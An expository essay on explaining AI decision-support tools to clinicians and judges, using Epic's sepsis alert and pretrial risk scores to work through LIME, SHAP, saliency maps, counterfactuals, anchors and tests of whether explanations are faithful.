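# Explaining AI advice to clinicians and judges: why the research is still immature and what an adequate explanation would be

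## What is being explained, to whom, and for what purpose?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the part of AI research that tries to show people why an AI system produced its output. Much of the demand for it comes from places where someone has to act on the output and answer for the result, and hospitals and courts are the standard examples. Both use decision support, which is software that gives advice, a score or an alert to a person who then makes the decision. The clinician or judge often cannot see how the software produced its output. Researchers have developed many methods to explain it, but they have not agreed on what an explanation is or how to tell a good one from a bad one. This is partly because the word "explanation" covers several things, which different people want for different reasons.

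### A sepsis alert and a bail score

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that computes a sepsis score between 0 and 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. Staff receive an alert when the score exceeds the hospital's threshold. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication.

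By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the current version of the sepsis prediction model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. So a doctor who gets an alert knows that it is probably false, and the score shown with it doesn't help much, since a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. She would like to know what in this patient's record triggered the alert.

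The courtroom case is simpler. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge at a first hearing decides whether an arrested person goes free on a signature or must deposit cash bail. For some hearings the judge receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy to produce a recommendation, which the judge treats as advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial there. The judge's decisions departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it, and in about a quarter when the judge had.

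Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) prints the full point tables, so anyone can work out a PSA score by hand. For example, suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old man for a non-violent offence while an earlier charge is pending. He has one misdemeanour conviction, has never served a sentence, and missed one court date last year. For the risk of a new arrest, he gets 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. These 7 points convert to a score of 5 on a scale of 1 to 6. His score would be 4 if he were 23, or 3 if he were still 21 but had no pending charge.

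Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids court staff from doing this sum by hand, to avoid errors. It also requires every report to show the person's result on all nine factors, so anyone with the report and the tables can check the computer's arithmetic.

The PSA is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough by design that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Epic's sepsis model is opaque. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model may be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. The 2018 version of Epic's model was opaque because it was secret. It was a penalised logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of the inputs, which an outsider might have followed had it not been proprietary. The 2022 version is also too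 complicated, because it adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and a clinician could not trace a score through them even with the specification. Epic shares the full details of how it developed the model only with its customers.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, is also opaque on both counts. It draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire, according to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018). The R Street Institute (2023), an American think tank, compared such tools and listed each of the PSA's factors, but for COMPAS it could give only headings such as "substance use" and "living situation". COMPAS came out of years of sociological research rather than modern machine learning, so a model doesn't have to be advanced to be opaque.

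A simple type of model does not guarantee that people can follow it, either. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) considers a strict test that requires a person to be able to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A weighted sum with enough inputs fails this test, and a compact neural network may come closer to passing.

### Computation, general behaviour and justification

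Early medical programs could give a kind of explanation that the sepsis model cannot. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise on infections, held its knowledge as if-then rules. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the group's own account, traces the explanations to debugging. Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, had added a command that displayed the rule in use as programming code. His colleagues saw that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions. By 1975 a user could type WHY repeatedly to get from a question about the patient to the goal behind it. The explanation matched the computation because the program printed the rule it was actually applying.

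William Clancey found that MYCIN's explanations were still incomplete when he tried to use its rules to teach medical students. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* analyses at length the rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under 8. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program did not contain that reason, so MYCIN could display the rule but not justify it.

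People who ask for an explanation may want at least three different things. One is how the model computed a particular output. For the man with the score of 5, it added 2, 3, 1 and 1. Another is how the model behaves in general. A pending charge, for example, adds three points to anyone's score for new arrest, more than any other factor can. The third is why the decision is justified. That would mean showing why an unproven charge should count against him, and why a 5 is reason enough to demand bail. Neither answer is in the point tables, so both have to come from data on rearrests and from legal argument.

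A model can do well on the first two and badly on the third. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Using the model to decide who needs urgent care would have taken that treatment away from them.

When lawyers ask for an explanation, they usually mean the reasons for one outcome. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) proposes that such an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. In the sepsis case, these would be which factors mattered most to this alert, whether it would still have gone off if one laboratory result had been normal, and why it went off for this patient but not for the one in the next bed with similar readings.

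### Explanations made after the fact

Most machine-learned models have no readable rules. As these models spread through medicine and other fields, researchers turned to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure generates an account of a model's output after the model has been built. Many of these explanations are local, meaning they cover the output for one case rather than the model's general behaviour. The best known methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), give each input a number for its contribution to the output.

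In May 2017 DARPA, the American defence research agency, announced a programme to fund research on explainable AI. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) credits the programme with spurring work across the field. Lipton criticised papers for using "interpretability" as if it were a technical term when it had no agreed meaning. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) observed that evaluation rested largely on "you'll know it when you see it", and called for proper tests.

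A post-hoc explanation can look right and still be wrong about the model, so we can't rely on knowing a good one when we see it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. Training a program to write explanations using examples that people wrote will make its explanations plausible, but nothing in the training makes them faithful.

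Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, without using race. Both inputs are correlated with race in the data, so a second model that imitates the first could match most of its predictions with a rule based on race. The resulting explanation would be, "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." This is false as a description of the first model, though many judges would find it believable. A defence lawyer who relied on it would challenge a factor the model doesn't use, and might miss an error in the client's criminal record that affected the prediction.

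Rudin thinks something like this has already happened. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own statistical model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its analysis assumed that the score changes with age in a straight line. Rudin and colleagues found signs of a curve, and after they subtracted their estimate of the age effect, the scores no longer clearly depended on race. ProPublica's account may therefore be unfaithful, but Rudin and colleagues admit that they cannot confirm this, since only the company has the formula.

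Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who trusts a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a reoffending score. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Asking doctors whether an explanation seems sensible therefore measures only its plausibility. They do not expect perfect faithfulness from any method, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They would settle for knowing when an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of case.

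### Who wants an explanation, and what for

The clinician must act on the alert or dismiss it, and she is morally and legally responsible for that choice. She has little time at the bedside. An explanation is useful to her if it points to something she can check against the patient, or if it shows that the alert adds nothing to what she already knows.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic sepsis model's success at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". Wong and colleagues note that the original version used antibiotics as a predictor, but a doctor who has ordered antibiotics has little need for software to suggest an infection.

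The evidence on the newer version is mixed. Wong and colleagues found only a small drop in performance when they measured it against the first signs that clinicians had recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues kept only the predictions made before the first lactic acid test, which doctors commonly order when they suspect sepsis. The model's ability to rank patients with sepsis above the others fell from 0.89 to 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

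A judge has to combine the score with everything it leaves out, and so must know what it already includes. Rudin says that COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges don't know this. Judges can look up how the PSA uses the current charge. A violent charge counts towards the violence flag but does not affect the other two scores.

The defendant wants to be able to find a mistake and have it corrected, which is called contestability. Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases of people who received wrong COMPAS scores because of errors in their criminal histories and had no way to correct them after the decision. Rudin points out that with more than 130 entries per person, a typing error rate of 1% would leave at least one error in over half of all questionnaires. Lipton argues that an explanation can help here only if it makes claims that somebody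 could show to be false, and if there is a way to change the decision when they are.

Patients differ from staff because they do not receive the alert. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that society demands an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when knowing about an error would be useful, and when there is reason to suspect one. All three conditions are rarely met when a patient's treatment goes well, but they may well be met when the model misses a patient's sepsis. That patient will want to know what happened, and will probably ask months later with a lawyer's help.

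Developers want to find faults, as Shortliffe did, and can spend days on technical output that would be useless on a ward. Regulators care about how the system behaves across populations and whether it relies on legally prohibited factors, which explanations of single cases can miss. For example, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in one health system and 37 in another to catch 60% of sepsis cases, a difference that the explanation of one alert would not reveal.

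One text may not serve all these people. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that users' needs depend on their available time and expertise, among other things. Adjusting length and vocabulary may be easier than reconciling the purposes of an explanation, some of which conflict. The MYCIN group wanted explanations both for debugging and for persuading physicians to accept the program's conclusions. A plausible explanation can persuade physicians even if it misrepresents how the program reached its conclusion, but debugging requires a faithful one. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to please their audience may produce "misleading but plausible explanations", even unintentionally.

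Practitioners still pursue these aims side by side. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Respondents could pick more than one goal. Twenty wanted to increase trust, 18 to debug a model, and three mentioned complying with regulations. Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

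## How do the common explanation methods work?

Most post-hoc methods change a model's input, record how the output changes, and condense the results into something short enough to read. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing methods, including LIME and SHAP, work by simulating the removal of inputs. The methods differ in how they remove an input, which part of the model's behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results. Whoever sets up the explanation makes these choices, and different choices can produce different explanations for the same model and patient.

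### A model with two inputs

Imagine a sepsis model that uses only two signs. One is a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and the other is an age over 70. The model gives these risks:

| | Aged 70 or under | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lactate | 10% | 20% |
| High lactate | 30% | 70% |

The system sends an alert when the risk is above 50%. A patient with both signs has a risk of 70%, so the doctor gets an alert and wants to know how much each sign contributed to it.

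The obvious approach is to take away one sign at a time and measure how far the risk falls, but the results can add up to more than the signs' combined effect. Suppose a patient's risk is 70%. With normal lactate it would be 20%, so lactate accounts for 50 percentage points. If the patient were younger it would be 30%, so age accounts for 40. These add up to 90 points, but the patient's risk is only 60 points higher than that of someone with neither sign.

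The sum is too large because the signs reinforce each other. High lactate alone adds 20 points to the 10% baseline and age alone adds 10, which would bring the risk to 40%. The remaining 30 points appear only when the patient has both signs. Statisticians call this an interaction. Removing one sign at a time counts those 30 points twice, and any method that gives each sign a single number has to assign them to one sign, the other, or both.

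### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour around a single case. Their method, LIME, first describes the case as a list of items that a person can understand, each either present or absent. The items are words for a text and patches of similar pixels for an image. LIME then makes many altered copies of the case by switching off items at random, and runs the model on every copy. Finally, it fits a weighted sum of the items to the model's outputs, giving copies closer to the original more influence on the fit. The sum uses no more than a set number of items, and their weights are the explanation.

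In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the original model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original. Closeness is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original. The user picks σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

The sepsis patient has only four possible versions, so suppose LIME uses each one once. If all four have equal weight, the best fit gives 35 points to lactate and 25 to age. If the weight halves for each sign that LIME switches off, lactate gets 40 and age gets 30. If the weight drops to a quarter each time, they get 44 and 34. The more steeply the weight drops, the closer the results get to the 50 and 40 that came from removing one sign at a time.

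A LIME weight of 40 therefore means that high lactate adds 40 points in the simple model that best imitates the sepsis model near this patient. The sepsis model itself adds 20 points for high lactate in a younger patient and 50 in an older one, but never 40.

Besides σ, the user chooses the items, what switching one off means, and how many items to show. With a limit of one, the doctor would see only lactate. The choice of items also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of patches could explain because the colour is everywhere in the picture. They also warn that a weighted sum may fit badly if the model is very irregular near the case, though LIME can measure and report the fit. When all four versions of the sepsis patient count equally, the fitted sum gives the actual patient a risk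 of 62.5% instead of the model's 70%.

LIME can still help find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group. A developer who saw this would know not to trust the accuracy figure.

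### SHAP

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time and we note how much the profit rises as each arrives. An employee's Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order of arrival.

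For the sepsis patient, lactate and age can be added in two orders. Adding lactate first raises the risk from 10% to 30%, and adding it second raises the risk from 20% to 70%. Lactate's value is the average of these two increases, 35 percentage points. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to 60 points, which is the difference in risk between this patient and one with neither sign.

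The general formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, where s is the number of inputs in S and v(S) is the model's output when it has only those inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

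The number of sets doubles with each added input. Thirty inputs give over a billion sets, so software either samples some of them or uses shortcuts for particular types of model, such as decision trees.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) gives an equivalent formula in which the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the inputs involved. Lactate gets its own 20 points plus half of the 30-point interaction, for a total of 35, and age gets its own 10 plus the other half, for a total of 25. Another rule, the proportional Shapley value, divides the interaction in proportion to what each input contributes alone, which would give lactate 40 points and age 20.

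The choice of rule for dividing an interaction between inputs can change the sign of an input's share. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) examines a heart disease model and an interaction between cholesterol and two measurements from an exercise test. Equal division gives cholesterol a share of +0.0034, which suggests that it helped push the prediction towards disease. A rule that follows the inputs along a path between two patients gives it −0.0044. Both amounts are tiny, but a doctor who looked only at the sign would draw opposite conclusions from the two rules.

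*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and makes the case for equal division. Lundberg and Lee listed three properties that an explanation of this kind should have: the numbers add up to the model's output, an absent input gets zero, and an input's number does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. They showed that only Shapley values have all three. They also showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if the closeness weights follow a particular formula, which forces the simple model to match the real one exactly when all inputs are present and when none are.

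This result leaves open what it means for an input to be absent. A model that expects two inputs won't run on one, so something has to fill the gap. Chen and colleagues describe three main options:

- **Baseline:** use the value from a fixed reference case. The example so far has done this, with a patient who has neither sign as the reference.
- **Marginal:** use values from patients drawn at random from the data, and average the outputs.
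- **Conditional:** do the same, but draw only from patients who match this one on the inputs that are present.

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are over 70, a fifth have high lactate, and the two are unrelated. The average risk is then 22%. Under the marginal option, the patient's Shapley values are 34 points for lactate and 14 for age, which add up to the 48-point difference between the average risk and the patient's 70%. Age counts for less than before because half of the hospital's patients are also over 70.

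The conditional option can credit an input that the model never uses if that input is correlated with one it does use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed this in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* with a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten inputs. Conditional Shapley values gave the other seven some credit, while baseline Shapley values gave them none. Sundararajan and Najmi think that having so many versions makes the proof of uniqueness "meaningless". Covert and colleagues defend the conditional option, arguing that it is the only one consistent with the standard rules of probability. The baseline and marginal options can mix values from different patients into a combination that no real patient would have. They still seem better for finding out which inputs the model uses, and the conditional option seems better for finding out what each measurement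 indicates about the model's output.

SHAP is common in medicine. Gambetti and colleagues list systems that use it in endocrinology, oncology, critical care and geriatrics. For each patient, the framework in *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) lists every input's name, value and Shapley value, sorted by Shapley value. A doctor can read such a list quickly, but can easily infer more from it than it supports.

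In our example, a value of 35 means that high lactate raised the risk by an average of 35 points across the orders, compared with a patient who has neither sign. If the lactate were normal, the risk would fall by 50 points, not 35. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) describe a doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old heart patient. She can't assume that patients of a similar age have similar values, or that this patient's predicted risk would rise with age just because older patients have higher values. In one of their examples, the SHAP values of similar patients rose with age, but the patient's own prediction fell when they changed only his age.

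### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

A chest X-ray has too many pixels for such a list, so methods for images usually produce a saliency map. The basic version uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes slightly.

The sepsis model has no gradient because its signs are either present or absent, but we can give it one by letting L and A run from 0 to 1 and joining the four risks with the formula 10 + 20L + 10A + 30LA. For the patient with both signs, the gradient is 50 for lactate and 40 for age, the same values we get by removing one sign at a time. Integrated gradients, a related method, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the patient and multiplies it by the change in each input. This gives 35 and 25, the same as the Shapley values. These matches come from the simple formula, and a real neural network may not produce them.

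In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied gradients to image classifiers. They calculated how fast the network's score for a class, such as "dog", changed with each pixel, then dropped the plus and minus signs and displayed the sizes as a map. Where the map is brighter, a small change to the original image would affect the score more. The map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel in the image would raise or lower the score. It also doesn't show how covering a whole area would affect the score, since gradients describe only small changes.

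Gradient maps have another drawback. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used a photograph of a cat and a dog, and found that a refined type of gradient map looked almost the same whether they asked about the cat or the dog. Their own method works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. An image network of this kind contains many pattern detectors, and each produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes three steps:

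1. For each feature map Aₖ, it calculates how the class score would change with every cell of the grid, and averages the results into a single weight αₖ.
2. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds them all together.
3. It sets every negative total to zero and stretches the grid over the image as a heat map.

As a formula, the map is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ). If the class is "pneumonia", a bright area on the X-ray is one where the network found patterns that, on the whole, raise its pneumonia score. Because negative values are set to zero, the map never shows evidence against pneumonia. It is also coarse, with a grid of only 14 by 14 cells for the whole picture in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. A radiologist can see which region mattered, but not what the network responded to in that region.

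The user chooses the class and the layer, and both affect the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues found that earlier layers were much worse at telling classes apart. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, reports that saliency maps are the most widely used type of explanation in their field. It warns that Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP define importance differently, so some disagreement between them is expected.

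### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output, rather than listing contributions. Two apply to the sepsis patient: "if the lactate had been normal, there would have been no alert" and "if the patient had been 70 or younger, there would have been no alert". Either change is enough because it lowers the risk to 20% or 30%.

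Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this kind of explanation for people affected by automated decisions. They wanted such people to be able to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without having to follow the model's internal workings. To find a counterfactual x′ for a case x, a computer minimises

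λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output we want and d measures the distance between the two cases. The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the second keeps the changes small. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of distance measure greatly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues tested several measures on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to be different for a student to get an average prediction. For a strong student with a grade average of 3.7, the simplest measure gave an impossible grade average of −1.6. Grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. When they divided each difference by the typical spread of that input, only the exam score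 changed, from 48 to 32.4.

With that measure, the counterfactuals for both black students in the sample included being white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual with race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

Someone also has to decide which counterfactuals to show. The one about age doesn't help a patient decide what to do, because age can't be changed. The one about lactate is more useful to the doctor, who can repeat the test. But it describes the model, not the disease, so lowering the patient's lactate wouldn't necessarily cure the sepsis. It also assumes everything else stays the same, which is often unrealistic in a sick person.

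Counterfactuals also depend on the alert threshold. If the hospital set it at 25%, the patient would still trigger an alert at age 60, and only a normal lactate level would prevent the alert. The Shapley values would not change.

In practice the computer may not find the closest case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, distinguish strong counterfactuals, which are the closest possible cases with a different output, from weak ones, which only need to have a different output. Most software searches by trial and error and can guarantee only a weak one. Even a strong counterfactual describes a single altered case. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account, that doesn't guarantee she would have got it with $15,000, though she will naturally assume so.

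### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who created LIME, later worried that people couldn't tell which other cases an explanation applied to. *Anchors* (2018) gives the example of a model that judges whether a film review is positive. In "This movie is not bad", LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader might expect "not" to be positive elsewhere, but in "not good" it is negative.

An anchor is a rule that is enough to keep the output the same, almost regardless of the other inputs. Its precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the original case. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule. The user sets a minimum precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues put at 95%, and the computer looks for a rule that meets it with as much coverage as possible. It starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing each candidate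 on enough altered copies of the case to estimate its precision reliably.

In the hospital where half of the patients are over 70 and a fifth have high lactate, the rule "high lactate" has a precision of only 50%, because the model sends an alert only for the half of those patients who are over 70. The rule "high lactate and over 70" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 10%, so it is the anchor for our patient. For a patient with neither sign, "normal lactate" alone guarantees that there is no alert, and it covers 80% of patients.

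These results depend on where the altered copies come from. On a ward where 96% of patients are over 70, "high lactate" alone would pass the 95% test, so the explanation would omit age. Yet the same model would still send no alert for a younger patient with high lactate.

Ribeiro and colleagues also found anchors for a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be rearrested. One of the rules for predicting rearrest was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". They concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail. The model almost always predicts rearrest for a man who fits the whole description. The rule doesn't cover white men, so a defence lawyer would need a counterfactual to find out what the model would predict for a white man who was otherwise the same.

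### Concepts and examples

Some methods use concepts that doctors already use. A radiologist may care whether a lung nodule has spiky edges, which no single pixel can show. One method, TCAV, starts with two sets of images, with and without spiky edges, and finds the direction in the network's internal calculations that separates them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes its output as the fraction of cases in which the concept raises the score for a class such as "malignant". This fraction describes the model's general behaviour more than any one patient, and it depends on who chose the images. Example-based methods show the doctor earlier cases that the model treats as similar, and the doctor has to decide what counts as similar.

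### Why the answers differ

The doctor with the alert could now receive several explanations, and all of them are correct:

| Question | Answer for the patient with both signs |
|---|---|
| How far would the risk fall without this sign? | 50 points for lactate, 40 for age |
| What is each sign's fair share of the 60 points above the baseline? | 35 points for lactate, 25 for age |
| What change would have stopped the alert? | Normal lactate, or an age of 70 or under |

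Anyone can check these answers against the four risks in the first table. The two sets of numbers differ only because of the interaction. If the model predicted a 40% risk for patients with both signs, there would be no interaction, and removal, LIME and SHAP with the same baseline would all attribute 20 points to lactate and 10 to age.

One solution is to report the interaction separately. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) extends Shapley values to do this. The doctor would see 20 points for lactate, 10 for age and 30 for the combination, and could use these to work out every number in the first table. But with more inputs, the list soon becomes too long to read. The 137 variables in COMPAS would have 9,316 pairs, not counting larger combinations.

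The doctor can misjudge the alert if she misunderstands what the numbers measure. Suppose the hospital's alert threshold is 25% and she suspects that the laboratory mixed up the blood samples. If she takes the SHAP value of 35 as the effect of the lactate result, she will subtract it from 70% and conclude that without that result the risk would be 35%, still high enough for an alert. The risk would actually be 20%, so there would be no alert.

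## Do these explanations describe what the model does?

Anyone can check an explanation of the two-sign sepsis model against its table of four risks. A neural network that reads X-rays has no such table, so researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly. They damage a model and see whether its explanations change, delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, or build a model whose workings they know and see whether the explanation reveals them. Popular explanation methods have failed each of these tests, though the tests also have problems. More recently, researchers have used mathematics to study what a person could learn about a complicated model from an explanation, even if the software computed it perfectly.

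### Randomising the model

An image network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers it uses to combine its inputs. If someone replaces the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything. A saliency map that looks the same afterwards can't have shown what the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test. They randomised trained networks one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared each new map with the original. Maps made with plain gradients or Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps made with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however many layers they randomised. So did maps made with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM to get finer detail.

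In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a network could only memorise them. The networks got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than guessing on new ones. Yet the guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit as relevant. As a medical comparison, they say that a map of a CT scan explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses if it stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random.

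These maps look convincing because they trace the outlines of things. Someone who sees the outline of a bird on a map for "bird" will probably think the network based its answer on the bird. But an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without a trained model, produced very similar pictures.

Integrated gradients does badly if we compare pictures, because the bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomising. But it passes if we compare the plus and minus signs on the map, which were soon unrelated to the original ones.

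*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the test's results also depend on how one randomises the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the images too. When a picture contains one object, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. The study therefore used pictures with two objects and two networks, one trained to recognise the first object and the other to recognise the second. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, because its maps picked out the object that determined the answer and looked different from the maps of a random network.

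So the 2018 failures don't prove that guided backpropagation's output never depends on the model. Passing the test doesn't prove much either. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because different weights would give different speckle.

### Deleting inputs and retraining

A deletion test blanks out the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. If the ranking is right, the output should fall faster than when we blank out inputs at random. Some versions work in reverse, starting from a blank image. But an X-ray with holes in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because the missing part mattered.

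Retraining is a way around this. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a test called "remove and retrain", which deletes the top-ranked inputs from the data and trains a new model without them. The new model is fitted to data with those inputs missing, but the explanation was about the original model. The paper adds that people who rely on post-hoc explanations often have no access to the model, so they couldn't run the test.

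An explanation can be right and still fail one of these tests. Suppose two machines measure each patient's lactate, and a sepsis model uses only the first machine's result. An explanation that credits only that result is correct. It passes the deletion test, which measures what this model uses, because removing the result changes the output. But the retraining test measures what a model needs in order to predict well. If we retrain without the first machine's result, the new model will use the second machine's and predict just as well, so the explanation seems to have picked out something unimportant.

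Explanation methods do rank differently from one test to the next. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* kept only the highlighted part of a chest X-ray and recorded the network's prediction score as that part grew. On a summary score where higher is better, a refined version of integrated gradients got 0.735, a random mask got 0.683, and Grad-CAM, which passes the randomisation test, got only 0.594. One possible reason is that a random mask leaves bits of the whole chest visible, while Grad-CAM keeps one blob. The study advises caution with this summary score because the Grad-CAM maps looked more focused, but that is a judgement about plausibility. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test but does well on other measures.

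There is also some dispute about which inputs a correct explanation should mark as important. For example, a blood pressure cuff's readings might contain an error, and a second sensor might record only that error. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it needs the second reading even though that reading has no statistical connection with disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that LIME, SHAP, gradients, counterfactuals and the deletion test all give importance to inputs of this kind, and treats this as a fault. But the result seems correct as a description of the model. A developer would want to know that the model uses the sensor, though a doctor who took its importance as a clue about the patient's illness would be misled.

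### Radiologists' markings on chest X-rays

Radiologists can judge the more familiar question of whether the map highlights the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a test of this, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta and published in 2022. The test set had 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined every abnormality from a list of ten, and the researchers treated these outlines as the correct answer. Three other radiologists did the same task, and the researchers compared how closely they and seven saliency methods matched the outlines.

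Grad-CAM did best of the seven overall but worse than the radiologists. Its overlap with the correct outlines was 24% lower than theirs on average. On an easier measure, which only required the brightest point of the map to fall inside the outline, its score was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76% lower. Maps did worst on small or complicated shapes, partly because their resolution is low. Each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers a square about 140 pixels wide on a typical X-ray. For two of the ten findings, both affecting areas of lung tissue, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists'.

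The network's maps could be poor even when its predictions were good. It detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers with a near-perfect score of 0.97, but the brightest point of the map was on the device only 36% of the time.

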